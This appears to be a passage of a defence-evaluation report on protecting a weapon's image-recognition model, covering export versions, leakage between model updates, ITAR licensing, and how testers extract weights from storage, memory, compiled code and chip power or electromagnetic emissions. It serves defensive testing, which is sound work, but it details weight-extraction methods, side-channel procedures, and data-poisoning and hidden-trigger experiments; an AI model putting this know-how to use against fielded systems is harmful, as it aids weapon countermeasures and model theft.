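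The countermeasure time may also be much shorter for a known model. Engineers who want to stop a new jet drone have to build and test equipment, but a captor with a working copy of a recogniser can score camouflage designs against it on a desktop computer and then paint the best one on a vehicle. The two weeks in the table is an illustrative figure for this. In Zaporizhzhia, defenders have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, according to Tom's Hardware's account of the July strike. The sheeting was up within about three months of the first AI-guided Molniya flights in May. Nobody has said that the idea came from reading a module, and it would be obvious to anyone who had watched drones head for the tanks. No one has published evidence that the sheeting works.

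The laboratory's four to six months may already include the time staff spend studying the weapon. If so, adding a separate reading time for an unprotected device counts that work twice, and T_read should include only the delay that protection adds. A laboratory that has opened one version of a module will open the next faster if the hardware is the same, so testers should measure T_read after they have worked on an earlier version.

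The test suits the example recogniser's reporting threshold. If the owner changes the threshold in every unit each quarter and a captor needs two weeks to exploit it, the protections have to hold for two and a half months, which testers can check within an ordinary contract. The infrared signature of a foreign vehicle and the existence of a particular classified image fail the test however strong the encryption is, so the evaluator has to find out how much the weights themselves reveal about them.

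## Systems sold or lent to other states

A state that buys or borrows a loitering munition has intact units, spares, manuals and trained operators, and it may keep them for decades, whereas the captor described in the previous section had two years and thirty damaged units. Attackers usually have limited time, but Fraser (2024), in *FMS Readiness*, points out that time is no obstacle to someone who already possesses and controls the system. (FMS stands for Foreign Military Sales, the US programme for selling weapons to other governments.) Fraser wrote the article for Mercury Systems, which sells tamper-resistant electronics, but the point is sound.

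A buyer has more reason than a captor to leave the electronics alone, because it wants spare parts and future sales. A representative of its government may also have signed a certificate against unauthorised use and transfer, which US regulations published in the eCFR require for a licence to export classified technical data.

The certificate does not bind the buyer's enemies. Suppose a buyer fires 500 munitions in a war and one in a hundred lands with its computer still working, the same illustrative rate as before. The chance that the enemy recovers at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 percent. A buyer may also resell its stock, share it with an ally or fall out with the supplier. An evaluator should therefore describe two holders of an exported system, the buyer and its likely enemies.

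### Four ways to export a recogniser

Suppose the example recogniser's 6,000 classified images include every picture of three foreign vehicles and some pictures of the other nine classes. The supplier has four main choices.

| Option | What it protects | Cost in performance | Cost in trust | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export the same model | Nothing, beyond what the device's own protections hide | None | Low, since the buyer gets what the supplier uses | A loss or resale by the buyer exposes the supplier's fleet |
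| Export a nine-class version trained without the classified images | The three vehicles and all 6,000 images | Three classes, and probably some accuracy on the other nine | The buyer may suspect an inferior product | Developers start from the domestic weights, or somebody compares the two versions |
| Let the buyer train its own model | The supplier's images and target library | Depends on how many infrared images the buyer has | Low for the buyer, but the supplier no longer knows what the weapon will attack | The supplier provides starting weights that already contain its secrets |
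| Keep the model in a sealed module that only the supplier maintains | Weights, class names and threshold, while the seal holds | None at first, but the model ages if updates stop | High, since the buyer can't inspect the model | The buyer opens the module or learns from its outputs |

Exporting the same model lets allied forces share one set of test results, but the supplier's secrets then need protection until the slowest customer updates its units. If the buyer updates only once a year, the reporting threshold needs protection for eleven and a half months instead of two and a half, and for most of that time the units at risk are the buyer's.

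The third option hides the buyer's target list from the supplier. It can fail if the supplier tries to save the buyer time by offering weights already fine-tuned on the supplier's own 40,000 images, because this hands over the information the option was meant to protect.

Fraser advises designers to confine critical information to one component from the start, so that a later export does not require a redesign. A sealed module does this, but the buyer still has black-box access for as long as the weapon lasts, which is enough for some membership inference attacks. If relations between the two governments break down, the supplier's maintenance visits end but the buyer keeps the module. Putting the nine-class version in the sealed module is safer than either measure alone, because a broken seal would expose less.

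### Why buyers ask for the model and the data

A buyer is responsible for what its weapons hit, so it has good reason to test the recogniser against its own vehicles, its neighbours' vehicles and its own terrain. It may want to add a class for local targets or retrain the recogniser for desert heat. It may also worry about a hidden backdoor, or about needing the supplier's permission to update a weapon during a war. A buyer whose enemy adapts as quickly as Russia does could not wait a year for a new class.

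A supplier that refuses access can lose the sale. *New Trump Strategy Promotes U.S. Arms Industry* (Abramson and Klare, 2026) reports doubts about whether NATO members and other partners will keep buying American weapons or build their own. The doubts concern US arms policy in general rather than AI models, but a buyer that can neither inspect nor change the recogniser it owns has another reason to build its own.

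A supplier can meet some of these requests without handing over the weights, by letting the buyer run its own images through the model and see the results. That is enough to check whether the munition mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle, but not to rule out a backdoor, which may respond only to a trigger that the buyer never thinks to test.

### What a nine-class version gives away

The quickest way to make the export version is to delete three outputs from the final layer. If that layer has 256 weights and one constant for each class, which is a plausible size, this removes 771 of the model's 10 million parameters. The rest keep the values they had after training on the classified images. It is safer to start again from the public base model and train it only on the 34,000 unclassified images.

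Even a properly retrained version can behave badly when it meets a withheld vehicle, because softmax divides all the probability among the classes that the network knows. Suppose the domestic version gives the withheld vehicle a raw score of 6, a similar vehicle 4 and the other ten classes 0. The correct class gets a probability of 0.86, and the munition reports it. In the nine-class version, suppose the similar vehicle still scores 4 and the other eight classes 0:

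p = exp(4) / (exp(4) + 8) ≈ 0.87

This is above the 0.80 threshold, so the export munition reports the wrong vehicle. The mistake could be serious if the withheld vehicle belongs to a neutral state. A tenth "none of these" class would help, but training it on the withheld vehicles would put the classified images back into the weights. The supplier would have to train it on unclassified images of other vehicles and hope that it generalises to the withheld ones.

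Someone who holds both versions can compare them to find out which vehicles were withheld, which neither version reveals alone. Suppose the similar vehicle scores 3 instead of 4. The domestic version then gives the withheld vehicle a probability of 0.93, while the export version gives its highest probability, 0.72, to the similar vehicle, which is too low to report. For a vehicle that both versions can identify, the same raw scores give 0.93 and 0.94. Anyone who shows both versions enough images of many vehicles will find that the large disagreements cluster on the three withheld vehicles. Separately trained networks also disagree at random, so the comparison would take many images per vehicle.

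The domestic version alone gives a captor a list of twelve targets. Comparing it with the export version reveals the three that the supplier considered too sensitive to share, which suggests where its intelligence services have been looking. One holder could obtain both versions by capturing a domestic unit and borrowing an export unit from a friendly buyer, or two customers with different versions could cooperate. The supplier can reduce what the comparison reveals by also withholding a few harmless classes, but this makes the product less useful. An exported model can also be compared with its public base, which requires separate tests.

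### What successive updates give away

A buyer who receives updates can keep the old model and compare it with the new one. The differences partly reflect what the developer added to or changed in the training data.

*Updates-Leak* (2019) tested whether a model's outputs alone can reveal the data used to update it. Its attacks compared the model's outputs on a fixed set of inputs before and after an update to infer what the new data contained. In the simplest case, the update consisted of a single example. One attack predicted the example's class and another tried to reconstruct it. The experiments showed that the change in outputs leaks information about the new data. Because the attacks don't need the weights, a sealed module would not prevent them.

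Zanella-Béguelin, Rühle and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, also found that comparing language models before and after an update revealed detailed information about changes in the training data. Hui and Farokhi (2023), in *Information Leakage from Data Updates in Machine Learning Models*, found that when an update changed a detail in existing records, an attacker with both versions of the model learned more than one with only the new version. The attacker also guessed more accurately when many records had changed in the same way. For a recogniser, the closest equivalent would be a developer correcting the vehicle name on several hundred mislabelled images.

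It is uncertain how much of this applies to the example recogniser. Language models can reproduce text from their training data, while the recogniser produces only twelve scores, and a real update would add hundreds of images rather than one. But if an update adds 500 images, the files before and after it can differ by up to 10 MB. That is 20,000 bytes per new image, compared with the 250 bytes per image calculated earlier, and a patch of 128 by 128 pixels needs only about 16,000. The 20,000 figure is an upper limit, and much of the difference may be random, but file size no longer rules out the possibility that the updated model contains a copy of a new image.

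Testers should therefore receive each pair of consecutive versions that the buyer will hold, along with the newest model. The supplier can also delay sensitive additions and release them in a larger batch.

### Designing weapons for export

Two reviews by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describe what happened when the Pentagon left these decisions until late. *Defense Acquisitions* (2004) listed export, theft and combat loss as ways for technology to escape. It found that protection generally cost more and was harder to fit the later a programme added it. Two programme managers had declared that their systems contained no critical technologies. A Pentagon committee told both to reconsider, and one had to add anti-tamper protection as a condition of export. *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) found that the Pentagon still had no departmentwide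 direction on anti-tamper, and that one programme office could treat a technology as critical while another did not.

These findings are dated. The Pentagon issued a departmentwide anti-tamper directive in 2015, although Woods was still complaining in 2022 slides that critical program information was identified inconsistently. The larger change is a push to plan for export earlier. Executive Order 14268, *Reforming Foreign Defense Sales to Improve Speed and Accountability* (Federal Register, 2025), defines exportability as building technology protection into US systems early in acquisition so that partners can buy them, and it ordered a plan to make exportability an early requirement. According to IGCC (2026), a University of California research institute, the administration is redesigning acquisition around exportability.

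A 2022 U.S. Air Force instruction requires programme managers to record any reasonably probable foreign sale in the protection plan and to include exportability features in the requirements. Officials must also check that the buyer can protect the technology to substantially the same degree as the United States. For an image recogniser, the most important early decision is which training images go into which version, because removing their influence after training is much harder than leaving them out.

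The latest order, *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (Federal Register, 2026), dates from February. A legal commentary, JD Supra's *New Executive Order, ‘Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy’*, predicts that it will bring closer attention to how buyers use weapons and whether they transfer them to others. Inspectors can't count copies of a 10 MB file the way they count munitions in a warehouse.

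### Export licences for weights and training data

A company that sells a weapon directly to a foreign buyer needs a licence under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which also control "technical data". As of August 2026, eCFR's *Technical data* does not mention model weights, but it covers software directly related to defence articles and other information required to develop or operate them. The recogniser's weights therefore probably qualify, whether officials regard them as software or as information. The public base model probably does not, because the definition excludes information in the public domain.

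Training images may also count as technical data. ITAR's definition names photographs, and it includes classified information relating to weapons on the US Munitions List, which covers the items that ITAR controls. Unclassified images that the developer collected privately are less certain to count, because officials would have to decide whether they were required for the weapon's development.

The July 2026 text of the list on eCFR includes electro-optical ordnance guidance systems, a natural heading for an infrared recogniser that steers a munition. Another entry, for military electronics, covers equipment that "is being developed using classified information". The twelve-class version could fall under both entries. A nine-class version trained only on unclassified images might fall outside the second, but it would still need a licence because it guides a weapon.

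Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* likewise argues that weights may be controlled if they reflect the characteristics of a controlled system, and that a dataset may be technical data if it encodes targeting parameters. It also warns that helping a foreign customer to optimise or integrate a targeting system may be a "defense service" even if no files are transferred. A supplier may therefore need authorisation for its engineers' advice even when the buyer trains its own model. This is one law firm's reading and has no official force, but companies can ask the government to rule on a particular item.

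### Who reviews a government sale

For sales through the US government, the Pentagon decides whether to release the technology and any classified information that goes with it. GAO's *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026) describes the process. The military department that owns the technology looks for an existing policy or precedent. If it finds one, the request goes forward for final approval. If it finds none and lacks the authority to set a policy itself, specialists review the request. This initial search can take from a few days to a year, although officials told GAO that delays were rare.

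The specialist reviews that GAO names cover subjects such as stealth, secure communications, night vision and satellite navigation, but not machine learning. Reviewers could therefore examine a recogniser's infrared camera closely without anyone asking what someone could learn from its weights. A single refusal blocks a request, but officials often try to change the item until everyone can accept it. Such a compromise could easily produce a nine-class version, which is a reason to test that version for the comparison leak before offering it.

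No single office has authority over the whole process. The Pentagon told GAO that it had finished 26 of 33 planned reforms by May 2026 and would complete the rest by November. One official estimated that more than 70 percent of cases continue existing sales, including updates to technology the buyer already has, and that disclosure officers approve these under existing policy. An updated recogniser would be such a case. The officer would compare the request with earlier approvals, but the leak comes from comparing the new model with the old one. The supplier should therefore attach results from testing the two models together.

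## Testing whether the model can be read from storage or memory

The easiest way to get the weights out of a captured or purchased munition is to copy a file from its storage. If the developer has built the model into the munition's software, the holder has to reverse-engineer the program. If the developer has encrypted the storage, the holder can look for the weights in working memory while the recogniser runs. Testers should try these routes in the same order, because they could otherwise spend a month searching memory for weights that are stored in an ordinary file.

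### The model as a file

Nayan and colleagues measured how often app developers leave models readable in storage. They found 16,500 models in about 210,000 Android apps published since 2020, of which about 3,000 were unique. An existing tool could read 34 percent of the unique models as plain files, or 49 percent with duplicates included, and its success rate rose over the period. Weapons developers have more reason to protect their models than app developers do, but the unencrypted Russian modules show that some do not.

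Nayan and colleagues suggest an explanation that could also apply to weapons. Most available protections come from one vendor or work with one machine-learning framework, so a developer who uses anything else has to build its own.

They also cite an earlier study that found a single model in more than 80 apps. If the supplier of the example recogniser also puts its weights in a training simulator and a cheaper drone, a holder needs only the least protected of the three products to extract them, so the test should cover all three.

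To use a copied file as a working recogniser, the holder must know the patch size, the pixel scaling and the order of the classes, and may have to work these out from the surrounding code. Testers should record whether they recovered these details as well as the weights.

### Why encrypted storage is not enough

Encryption at rest makes the model unreadable in storage and adds little delay. In tests by Nayan and colleagues, a phone decrypted a 1 MB model in 0.02 seconds. Decryption time grows in proportion to file size, so the 10 MB example recogniser would take about 0.2 seconds on the same phone, once per flight.

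The processor needs the unencrypted weights to do its arithmetic. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data are far too slow for practical use, so a readable copy of the weights is in memory whenever the recogniser runs. The munition also needs the key to decrypt them. Nobody can type in a password after launch, so the key is usually somewhere on board. Earlier researchers found apps that shipped the key in the same package as the model.

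One memory-reading tool recovered models protected by three layers of encryption, according to its developers. When Nayan and colleagues tried it on ten encrypted models from their own collection, they recovered none in usable form. Some apps blocked the tool, some never started their machine-learning functions, and others required a local bank account or phone number. The tool also had trouble finding where a model began and ended in memory. The encryption did not cause these failures, so the result is weak evidence of how well it protects a model. A munition might present a similar obstacle if it loads the recogniser only after launch, but a captor with two years and thirty units has time to overcome that.

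### Measuring how good a copy is

Someone who copies the file has the original. The other routes can produce a copy that is only partly right, and testers need three measures to describe it:

- **Exact weight recovery** is the share of the weights that are identical to the original's.
- **Task accuracy** is the share of test images that the copy classifies correctly.
- **Fidelity** is the share of inputs on which the copy gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong.

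Accuracy compares the copy with the truth, while fidelity compares it with the original:

fidelity = (images both get right + images both get wrong in the same way) / all images

Suppose the example recogniser classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. The table shows three copies that also get 900 right.

| | Copy A | Copy B | Copy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Images both models get right | 900 | 840 | 800 |
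| Images both models get wrong | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Of these, images given the same wrong label | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| Fidelity | 100% | 87% | 80% |

Any of the copies would serve equally well for a captor who wants a working recogniser. But a captor who wants to hide vehicles from the original needs a copy that shows which images the original gets wrong. All of copy A's errors are also errors of the original. If the captor paints vehicles to resemble the images that copy B gets wrong, the original will still recognise about 60% of them. Copy C's errors are useless for hiding vehicles. Testers should therefore also report how many of the original's errors the copy repeats, since high overall fidelity can come mostly from easy images.

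For a weapon, the model's answer should include the decision to report nothing. If the original gives a vehicle a probability of 0.82 and the copy gives it 0.79, both name the same class, but only the original's score passes the 0.80 threshold for reporting it. A camouflage designer cares about the vehicles near that threshold.

### Recovering a model from compiled code

Developers often use a compiler to turn a trained model into a program for a particular chip. The program runs faster, and there may be no separate model file to copy. The program still contains the weights, mixed with machine instructions that are hard for a person to follow.

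In *NeuroDeX*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) built a tool that turns such programs back into ordinary models. They assumed that the attacker has the complete program, can run it and can watch its memory, but knows nothing about the architecture. The tool identifies each operation, partly by having a large language model read the code, then traces how the operations connect and copies the weights from memory. It rebuilt 88 non-quantised programs almost exactly, once the team had corrected a few errors. For eight quantised programs, the copies gave the same labels as the originals on an average of 72 percent of test inputs.

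The lower figure is the relevant one for the example recogniser, which has 8-bit weights, but it offers an owner little reassurance. The tool could read the stored integers but not always the scaling factor that converts each layer's integers back into ordinary weights, so it estimated the factors by training on the program's answers. A captor who worked out the factors directly could do better. Eight programs are also a small sample, and most of the networks in the study had 1,000 classes rather than twelve.

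A captor may not need to rebuild the model. Anyone who can copy the program and run it on the same type of commercial computer can test decoys against an exact copy of the model. Rebuilding it mainly speeds up the search for good decoys, because the captor can use the weights to calculate which changes to an image will lower a score.

In *NeuroScope*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2025) recover only a network's architecture and leave the weights to future work. Their tool ignores the program's instructions and uses the input and output values of each operation. They trained it on 1.2 million synthetic examples of twelve common operations, so it does not depend on a particular compiler. They tested it on two manufacturers' development boards, running four small or medium-sized networks, and rebuilt the exact architecture in 92 to 100 percent of trials. All the errors came from confusing two similar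 operations.

Knowing a model's architecture helps an attacker even without the weights. On a third board, Wu and colleagues examined a proprietary image classifier of unknown design and found that its architecture matched MobileNet v2, a well-known public network. They fine-tuned a public copy of that network on the classifier's answers to 1,000 images, then used it to design small image changes meant to make the classifier fail. Changes of medium strength reduced the classifier's accuracy from 74.4 percent to 37.6 percent. When they repeated the exercise with a different public network, as an attacker who did not know the architecture might, accuracy fell only to 49.9 percent.

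This method needs debugging access, which lets researchers pause the program and inspect its memory, and it needs the software to run on the ordinary processor instead of the AI accelerator. Wu and colleagues note that it fails if the owner has disabled debugging, and that TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running models on its Jetson modules, cannot fall back on the ordinary processor. This tool might therefore fail on a Jetson-based munition, though that would hardly matter if the munition's files were readable.

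### Recovering a running model from memory

The strongest results come from forensic research. In *AI Psychiatry*, Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024) wanted to help crash investigators examine the exact model a self-driving car had been running. They copied a computer's entire main memory and its graphics processor's memory while a model was active. Their software then searched the copies for the structures that TensorFlow and PyTorch, two common frameworks, use to keep track of a model.

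They tested five network designs on three versions of each framework, 30 models in all. The software recovered every weight, including all 94.6 million in the largest network, and took between 74 seconds and just under six hours. Each rebuilt model had the same accuracy as the original. Equal accuracy alone would be weak evidence that the models were rebuilt correctly, but it is convincing together with complete recovery of the weights.

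Oygenblik and colleagues assumed generous access. They had a complete copy of memory from a working desktop computer with standard software, and they expected a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that hides its contents from the rest of the device, to prevent the copying. A munition is more likely to run a compiled program than Python, so their software would need adapting. They argue that this takes only descriptions of a few more data structures, but they did not test it on embedded hardware.

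Besides the weights, the software extracts the network's input image from memory so that investigators can see what format the model expects. On a munition, this would disclose the patch size and pixel scaling, and possibly the last scene the camera recorded.

The study also illustrates why a captor would want the weights when the device can already answer queries. Oygenblik and colleagues planted hidden triggers in some of the models and then searched for them. A method that used only the models' outputs found none, while one that used the recovered weights found the affected class in every poisoned model in less than a twenty-fifth of the time. Although they compared only one method of each kind, and hidden triggers are not the same as natural blind spots, the gap is large.

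### Drones that learn in flight

Some drones keep training their models during a mission, so a captured model can differ from the one originally installed. In another experiment, Oygenblik and colleagues copied a network's memory every five minutes while it trained, and fed it poisoned images partway through. Its accuracy barely changed, from 95.5 percent just before the poisoning to 95.3 percent just after, but the success rate of the trigger planted by those images rose from almost zero to 97.9 percent. Someone who held the earlier version would have a copy with nearly the same accuracy and no sign of the new weakness.

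*FIRA*, by Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues, considers an owner who cannot recover a lost drone and has only the pre-flight model and whatever the drone sent back over a slow radio link. The system transmits the most influential weight changes during the flight. In 48 simulated crashes, it determined with 95.8 percent accuracy whether the model had caused the crash, and 5 percent of the network's neuron groups were enough to detect poisoning. The study covers investigation by the owner and does not attempt to extract a model from wreckage.

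If a munition learns in flight, its captor may hold the only complete copy of the final model. Testers should compare anything they extract with the weights in the unit itself, because the developer's master file is out of date. They should also treat the radio link as another place where weights can leak, although Huang and colleagues assume that it is secure. Neither point applies to the example recogniser, which does not learn in flight.

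### The checks, in order

Testers should work on complete production units with mission data loaded. Because they work for the owner, they know the weights and can search for them directly, which a captor cannot do.

| Check | What the testers do | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What is stored | Copy every storage device in the munition, including old software versions, update packages and logs, and do the same for simulators and maintenance equipment | Every item found is already in the disclosure table |
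| 2. In what form | Search the copies for stretches of the known weights, the class names and the threshold | No match for any model version still in service |
| 3. Where the keys are | Look for keys in storage and in the program, and find out whether one key opens every unit | No usable key in a unit without power, and no key that opens another unit |
| 4. What appears in memory | Try to copy the memory of a running unit and search it in the same way | No weights recovered within the agreed time and number of units |
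| 5. What remains after power loss | Cut the power and search again, then restart the unit, both with and without triggering zeroization | No readable weights after the power cut, and none after a restart that follows zeroization |

A failure at the second check shows that a captor can get the model, but the testers should still run the remaining checks. The owner will probably respond by encrypting the file, and will then need to know whether the key and the memory are also exposed.

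The agreed time in the fourth check is based on the secret's lifetime, such as the two and a half months calculated earlier for a reporting threshold that changes every quarter.

The last check matters because published work offers little help with it. Oygenblik and colleagues studied computers that were still running. Ordinary working memory loses its contents when the power goes, though not instantly, and software may have written temporary copies to permanent storage. A restart is often the larger problem, because a munition that still has its key will decrypt the model again. Testers should record results separately for when zeroization works and when it fails, since at least one captured unit is likely to have its keys intact.

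If the testers obtain only an imperfect copy, they need a baseline for judging its fidelity. They can train a recogniser from the same public base model, using only images that a captor could plausibly collect, and measure how often it agrees with the original. An extracted copy with a fidelity of 72 percent has disclosed very little if this baseline is 70 percent, but it is a serious leak if the baseline is 40 percent.

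### How a test can mislead

The most common shortcut is to test a development board instead of a production munition. Development boards usually have debugging switched on and may use temporary keys, so an attack that succeeds there may fail on the real weapon. A board also lacks the munition's mission data and any leftover factory software, so testing it can miss attacks that would work on the weapon. The owner should draw test units from the stockpile.

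The search in the second check can miss weights that are present. Compilers often rearrange weights in memory to suit the chip, as Li and colleagues describe, so a stretch copied from the developer's master file may not appear in the program. Testers should take their search patterns from the production build.

Comparing a recovered model with the developer's file is also an unreliable test of fidelity. In one case, the model that Li and colleagues recovered agreed with the developer's original on every test input but with the compiled program on only 96.4 percent of them, because compiling had slightly changed the numbers. A captor who wants to fool the weapon needs a model that matches the compiled program.

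A failed attack may only mean that the tool did not work. Nayan and colleagues list 25 published extraction attacks, including those that use physical measurements or queries. Ten had public code, and the team reproduced eight of them, giving two graduate students up to a week for code that did not run at first. Even some of those eight failed on models from real apps: one because of incompatible log files, one because it could not load the models, and one because it supported only outdated hardware. Where the team measured energy use, an attack took roughly 30 joules, about what a laptop uses in a second. The main requirement was skilled labour, and a state laboratory can supply far more of it than two students for a week.

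Before attacking the protected munition, testers can run the same method on an identical unit with its protections switched off, as a control. If they recover the weights from that unit but not from the protected one, the protection probably made the difference. If they recover nothing from either, they have learned only that their method does not work on this hardware.

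## Testing physical leakage and copying by queries

If testers find no weights in storage or memory, a captor still has two ways to attack the model. The chip uses the weights every time it processes an image, so the captor can look for traces of them in the chip's power consumption or electromagnetic emission. The captor can also show images to the munition's camera and record the responses. Published attacks range from recovering one weight in a few hundred measurements to failing after millions, and much of the difference comes from what each team assumed.

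### Recovering one weight from power measurements

When a chip multiplies an input by a weight, it stores the product as ones and zeros. Writing those bits takes energy, so the chip's power consumption varies slightly with the data. Correlation power analysis, which cryptographers first used to steal encryption keys, exploits this variation.

The attacker feeds the chip known inputs and records a trace of its power use or emissions over time for each one. For every possible value of the weight, the attacker calculates the product with each input and counts the ones in its binary form. If the value is right, the chip should use more power when the count is higher, so the attacker keeps the value whose counts correlate best with the measurements.

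In the invented example below, the secret weight is 5. For an input of 3, a guess of 5 gives 15, or 1111 in binary, so the attacker predicts four ones.

| Input | Measured power | Ones if the weight is 3 | If it is 5 | If it is 7 | If it is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 17.8 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 16.4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 15.7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 11 | 20.1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
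| **Correlation with power** | | −0.26 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 |

The guess of 7 does fairly well only because there are so few traces. More traces would not separate 10 from 5, because doubling a binary number shifts its digits without changing the number of ones. Knowing how the weights were quantised can resolve this ambiguity. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Kraken* that developers commonly scale a block of weights so that the largest reaches the end of the 8-bit range. If one weight in the block must be 127, the attacker can rule out a solution in which every weight is twice as large.

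The attacker works through the layers in order, because the second layer's inputs are the first layer's outputs and the attacker can't calculate them without the first layer's weights. The attacker also has to know the architecture.

### Why networks are harder to read than ciphers

In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) tested how far this method can go under ideal conditions. They simulated an attacker who knows the architecture and receives bit counts with no measurement noise. They treated a copy as working if it matched the original's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a public set of small photographs in ten classes.

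| Target | Layers | Size | Noise-free traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES, a standard cipher | 1 | 16 key bytes | Fewer than 10, for the exact key |
| Small image network | 8 | 550,000 weights | About 5,000, for a working copy |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million weights | About 20,000, for a working copy |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million weights | More than 200,000 |

Depth affected the cost far more than size did. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, but the attack on ResNet-18 failed at the second-to-last layer after about 2,400 hours of graphics-processor time, worth more than $5,000. The example recogniser has 10 million weights, but this evidence suggests its resistance to the attack would depend mainly on how many layers it has.

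One reason is that data becomes less varied as it moves through a network. A recogniser reduces thousands of different pictures of a vehicle to one answer, and in the deeper layers many intermediate values are zero for almost every image. Zero times any weight is zero, so traces of those multiplications carry no information about the weight. For VGG-11, Qaiss and colleagues addressed this by choosing, for each weight, the position in the image where its inputs varied most. Without that step the attack failed even with 40,000 traces.

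Rounding is the other obstacle. The simulated networks used 16-bit floating-point numbers, which are about 0.008 apart between 8 and 16. If the chip has a running total of 8 and adds 0.003, it stores 8. It would also store 8 if a slightly different weight had produced 0.002, so the attacker can't tell the two weights apart. Even with 150,000 noise-free traces, the attack did not recover every weight of the 8-layer network exactly.

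A working copy is much easier to obtain than an exact one because rounding and ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, tend to remove small errors. Copies of the 8-layer network made from 5,000 traces were as accurate as the original. Small image changes designed on these copies fooled the original about as often as changes designed on the original. A captor who wants decoys would therefore gain little from the exact weights.

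The 5,000 figure applies if power consumption depends on how many bits change when the chip overwrites one value with the next. If it depends on the number of ones in the value, as in the toy example, the attacker needs 20,000.

The attack needed far more traces as noise increased. For the 8-layer network, it took about 200,000 traces at a noise level of 4 and 400,000 at a level of 8. At a level of 16, 800,000 were not enough. Qaiss and colleagues put the level in real measurements at about 850. At that level, the attack used 12.24 million traces and recovered only 33.9 percent of the first-layer weights in EfficientNet-B0, a common image network, and under 2 percent of the second layer's.

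The team estimated the figure of 850 indirectly, by adjusting its simulation until it reproduced the results of BarraCUDA, an earlier attack on an Nvidia edge chip. A laboratory with better equipment or a better method would therefore face less noise. The time needed would not stop a captor either, since collecting 12.24 million traces at 20 images a second takes about a week.

An attack that recovers only some of a model's layers can still be useful. When the team kept the recovered layers and trained the rest on ordinary images, it needed fewer images to match the original's accuracy, and the altered images it made fooled the original more often.

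Qaiss and colleagues tested only floating-point networks, so their study does not cover the example recogniser's number format. They suggest that integer networks may be easier to attack. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, and a chip that keeps its running totals as integers does not round away small products. The loss of variety in deeper layers should still occur in integer networks.

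### Attacks on real chips

Horvath and colleagues attacked 8-bit weights on a Jetson Orin Nano, from the same family as the modules found in Russian drones. They held a small electromagnetic probe over the exposed silicon and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. They report an average of 300,000 traces in one place and 100,000 in another, compared with millions for BarraCUDA. At 20 images a second, 100,000 traces take less than an hour and a half.

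The improvement came from predicting the chip's behaviour better. The processor runs calculations in groups of 32 threads, and the team predicted the emission of the whole group instead of a single thread. The team also combined measurements from several moments in each trace when the chip reuses the same weight. With three such moments, it identified one weight after about 10,000 traces.

The attack relied on exact control of the inputs. The chip adds four products before it stores a result, so an attacker would normally have to guess four 8-bit weights together, about 4.3 billion combinations instead of 256. The team avoided this by setting three of the four inputs to zero. A captor who can feed digital images to the first layer could do the same. A captor limited to the munition's thermal camera could not set individual pixels so precisely, and nobody can set the inputs of deeper layers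 directly. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) describes the same obstacle on another highly parallel accelerator, where the attacker must either guess all the weights processed together or place a probe over a single processing unit.

Horvath and colleagues also detected leakage from a desktop graphics card 100 cm away, through glass, while it ran a small language model. They assumed that the attacker already knew seven weights and was trying to recover the eighth. After 2 million traces, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth in the three cases. They do not consider the attack practical yet. A captor with the munition on a bench would not need to measure from a distance.

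In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) loaded known random weights onto a small Arm microcontroller and recorded 50,000 traces to learn how it leaks. They then recovered one unknown 32-bit weight exactly, with a 99 percent success rate from 171 further traces. The weight was the first in the first layer of a tiny network whose arithmetic ran as a slow software routine. The team learned the leakage on the same physical board that it later attacked, so the experiment does not show how well the method transfers from a purchased unit to a captured one.

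| Attack | Hardware and number format | What the team recovered | Traces | What the attacker needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qaiss and colleagues | Simulation, 16-bit floating point | Working copies of 8-layer and 11-layer networks, without noise | 5,000 and 20,000 | Architecture and realistic images |
| Horvath and colleagues, close range | Jetson Orin Nano, 8-bit integer | All 288 first-layer weights | 100,000 to 300,000 on average | Details of the chip's software, exact control of inputs, a probe at the chip |
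| Horvath and colleagues, 100 cm | Nvidia RTX 4090, 16-bit floating point | A short list of candidates for one weight at a time | 2 million | The seven neighbouring weights |
| Fillo and colleagues | Arm Cortex-M4, 32-bit floating point | The first weight of the first layer | 171, after 50,000 for practice | Architecture, exact control of one input, a programmable device of the same type |

None of these teams recovered a complete trained network from a physical chip, and Qaiss and colleagues know of no earlier team that has done so on an edge device. There is also little research on the kind of hardware that weapons use. Potluri and Koushanfar (2024) report in *SoK: Model Reverse Engineering Threats for Neural Network Hardware* that about 64 percent of the published attacks and defences concern chips that process one operation at a time, although parallel accelerators dominate commercial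 products.

### Measuring leakage and reducing it

Testers can check whether a chip leaks without extracting a weight. The usual method, Test Vector Leakage Assessment, compares traces recorded with one fixed input and traces recorded with random inputs:

t = (mean_fixed − mean_random) / √(variance_fixed / N_fixed + variance_random / N_random)

N is the number of traces in each set. By convention, a t-score above 4.5 or below −4.5 indicates a leak. The score grows with the square root of the number of traces, so a chip that scores 3 with 10,000 traces would score about 30 with a million. A pass therefore means little unless the report gives the number of traces. A fail shows that something leaks, but it could be the input image rather than the weights. Horvath and colleagues also compared fixed weights with random ones, which is more relevant to weight theft.

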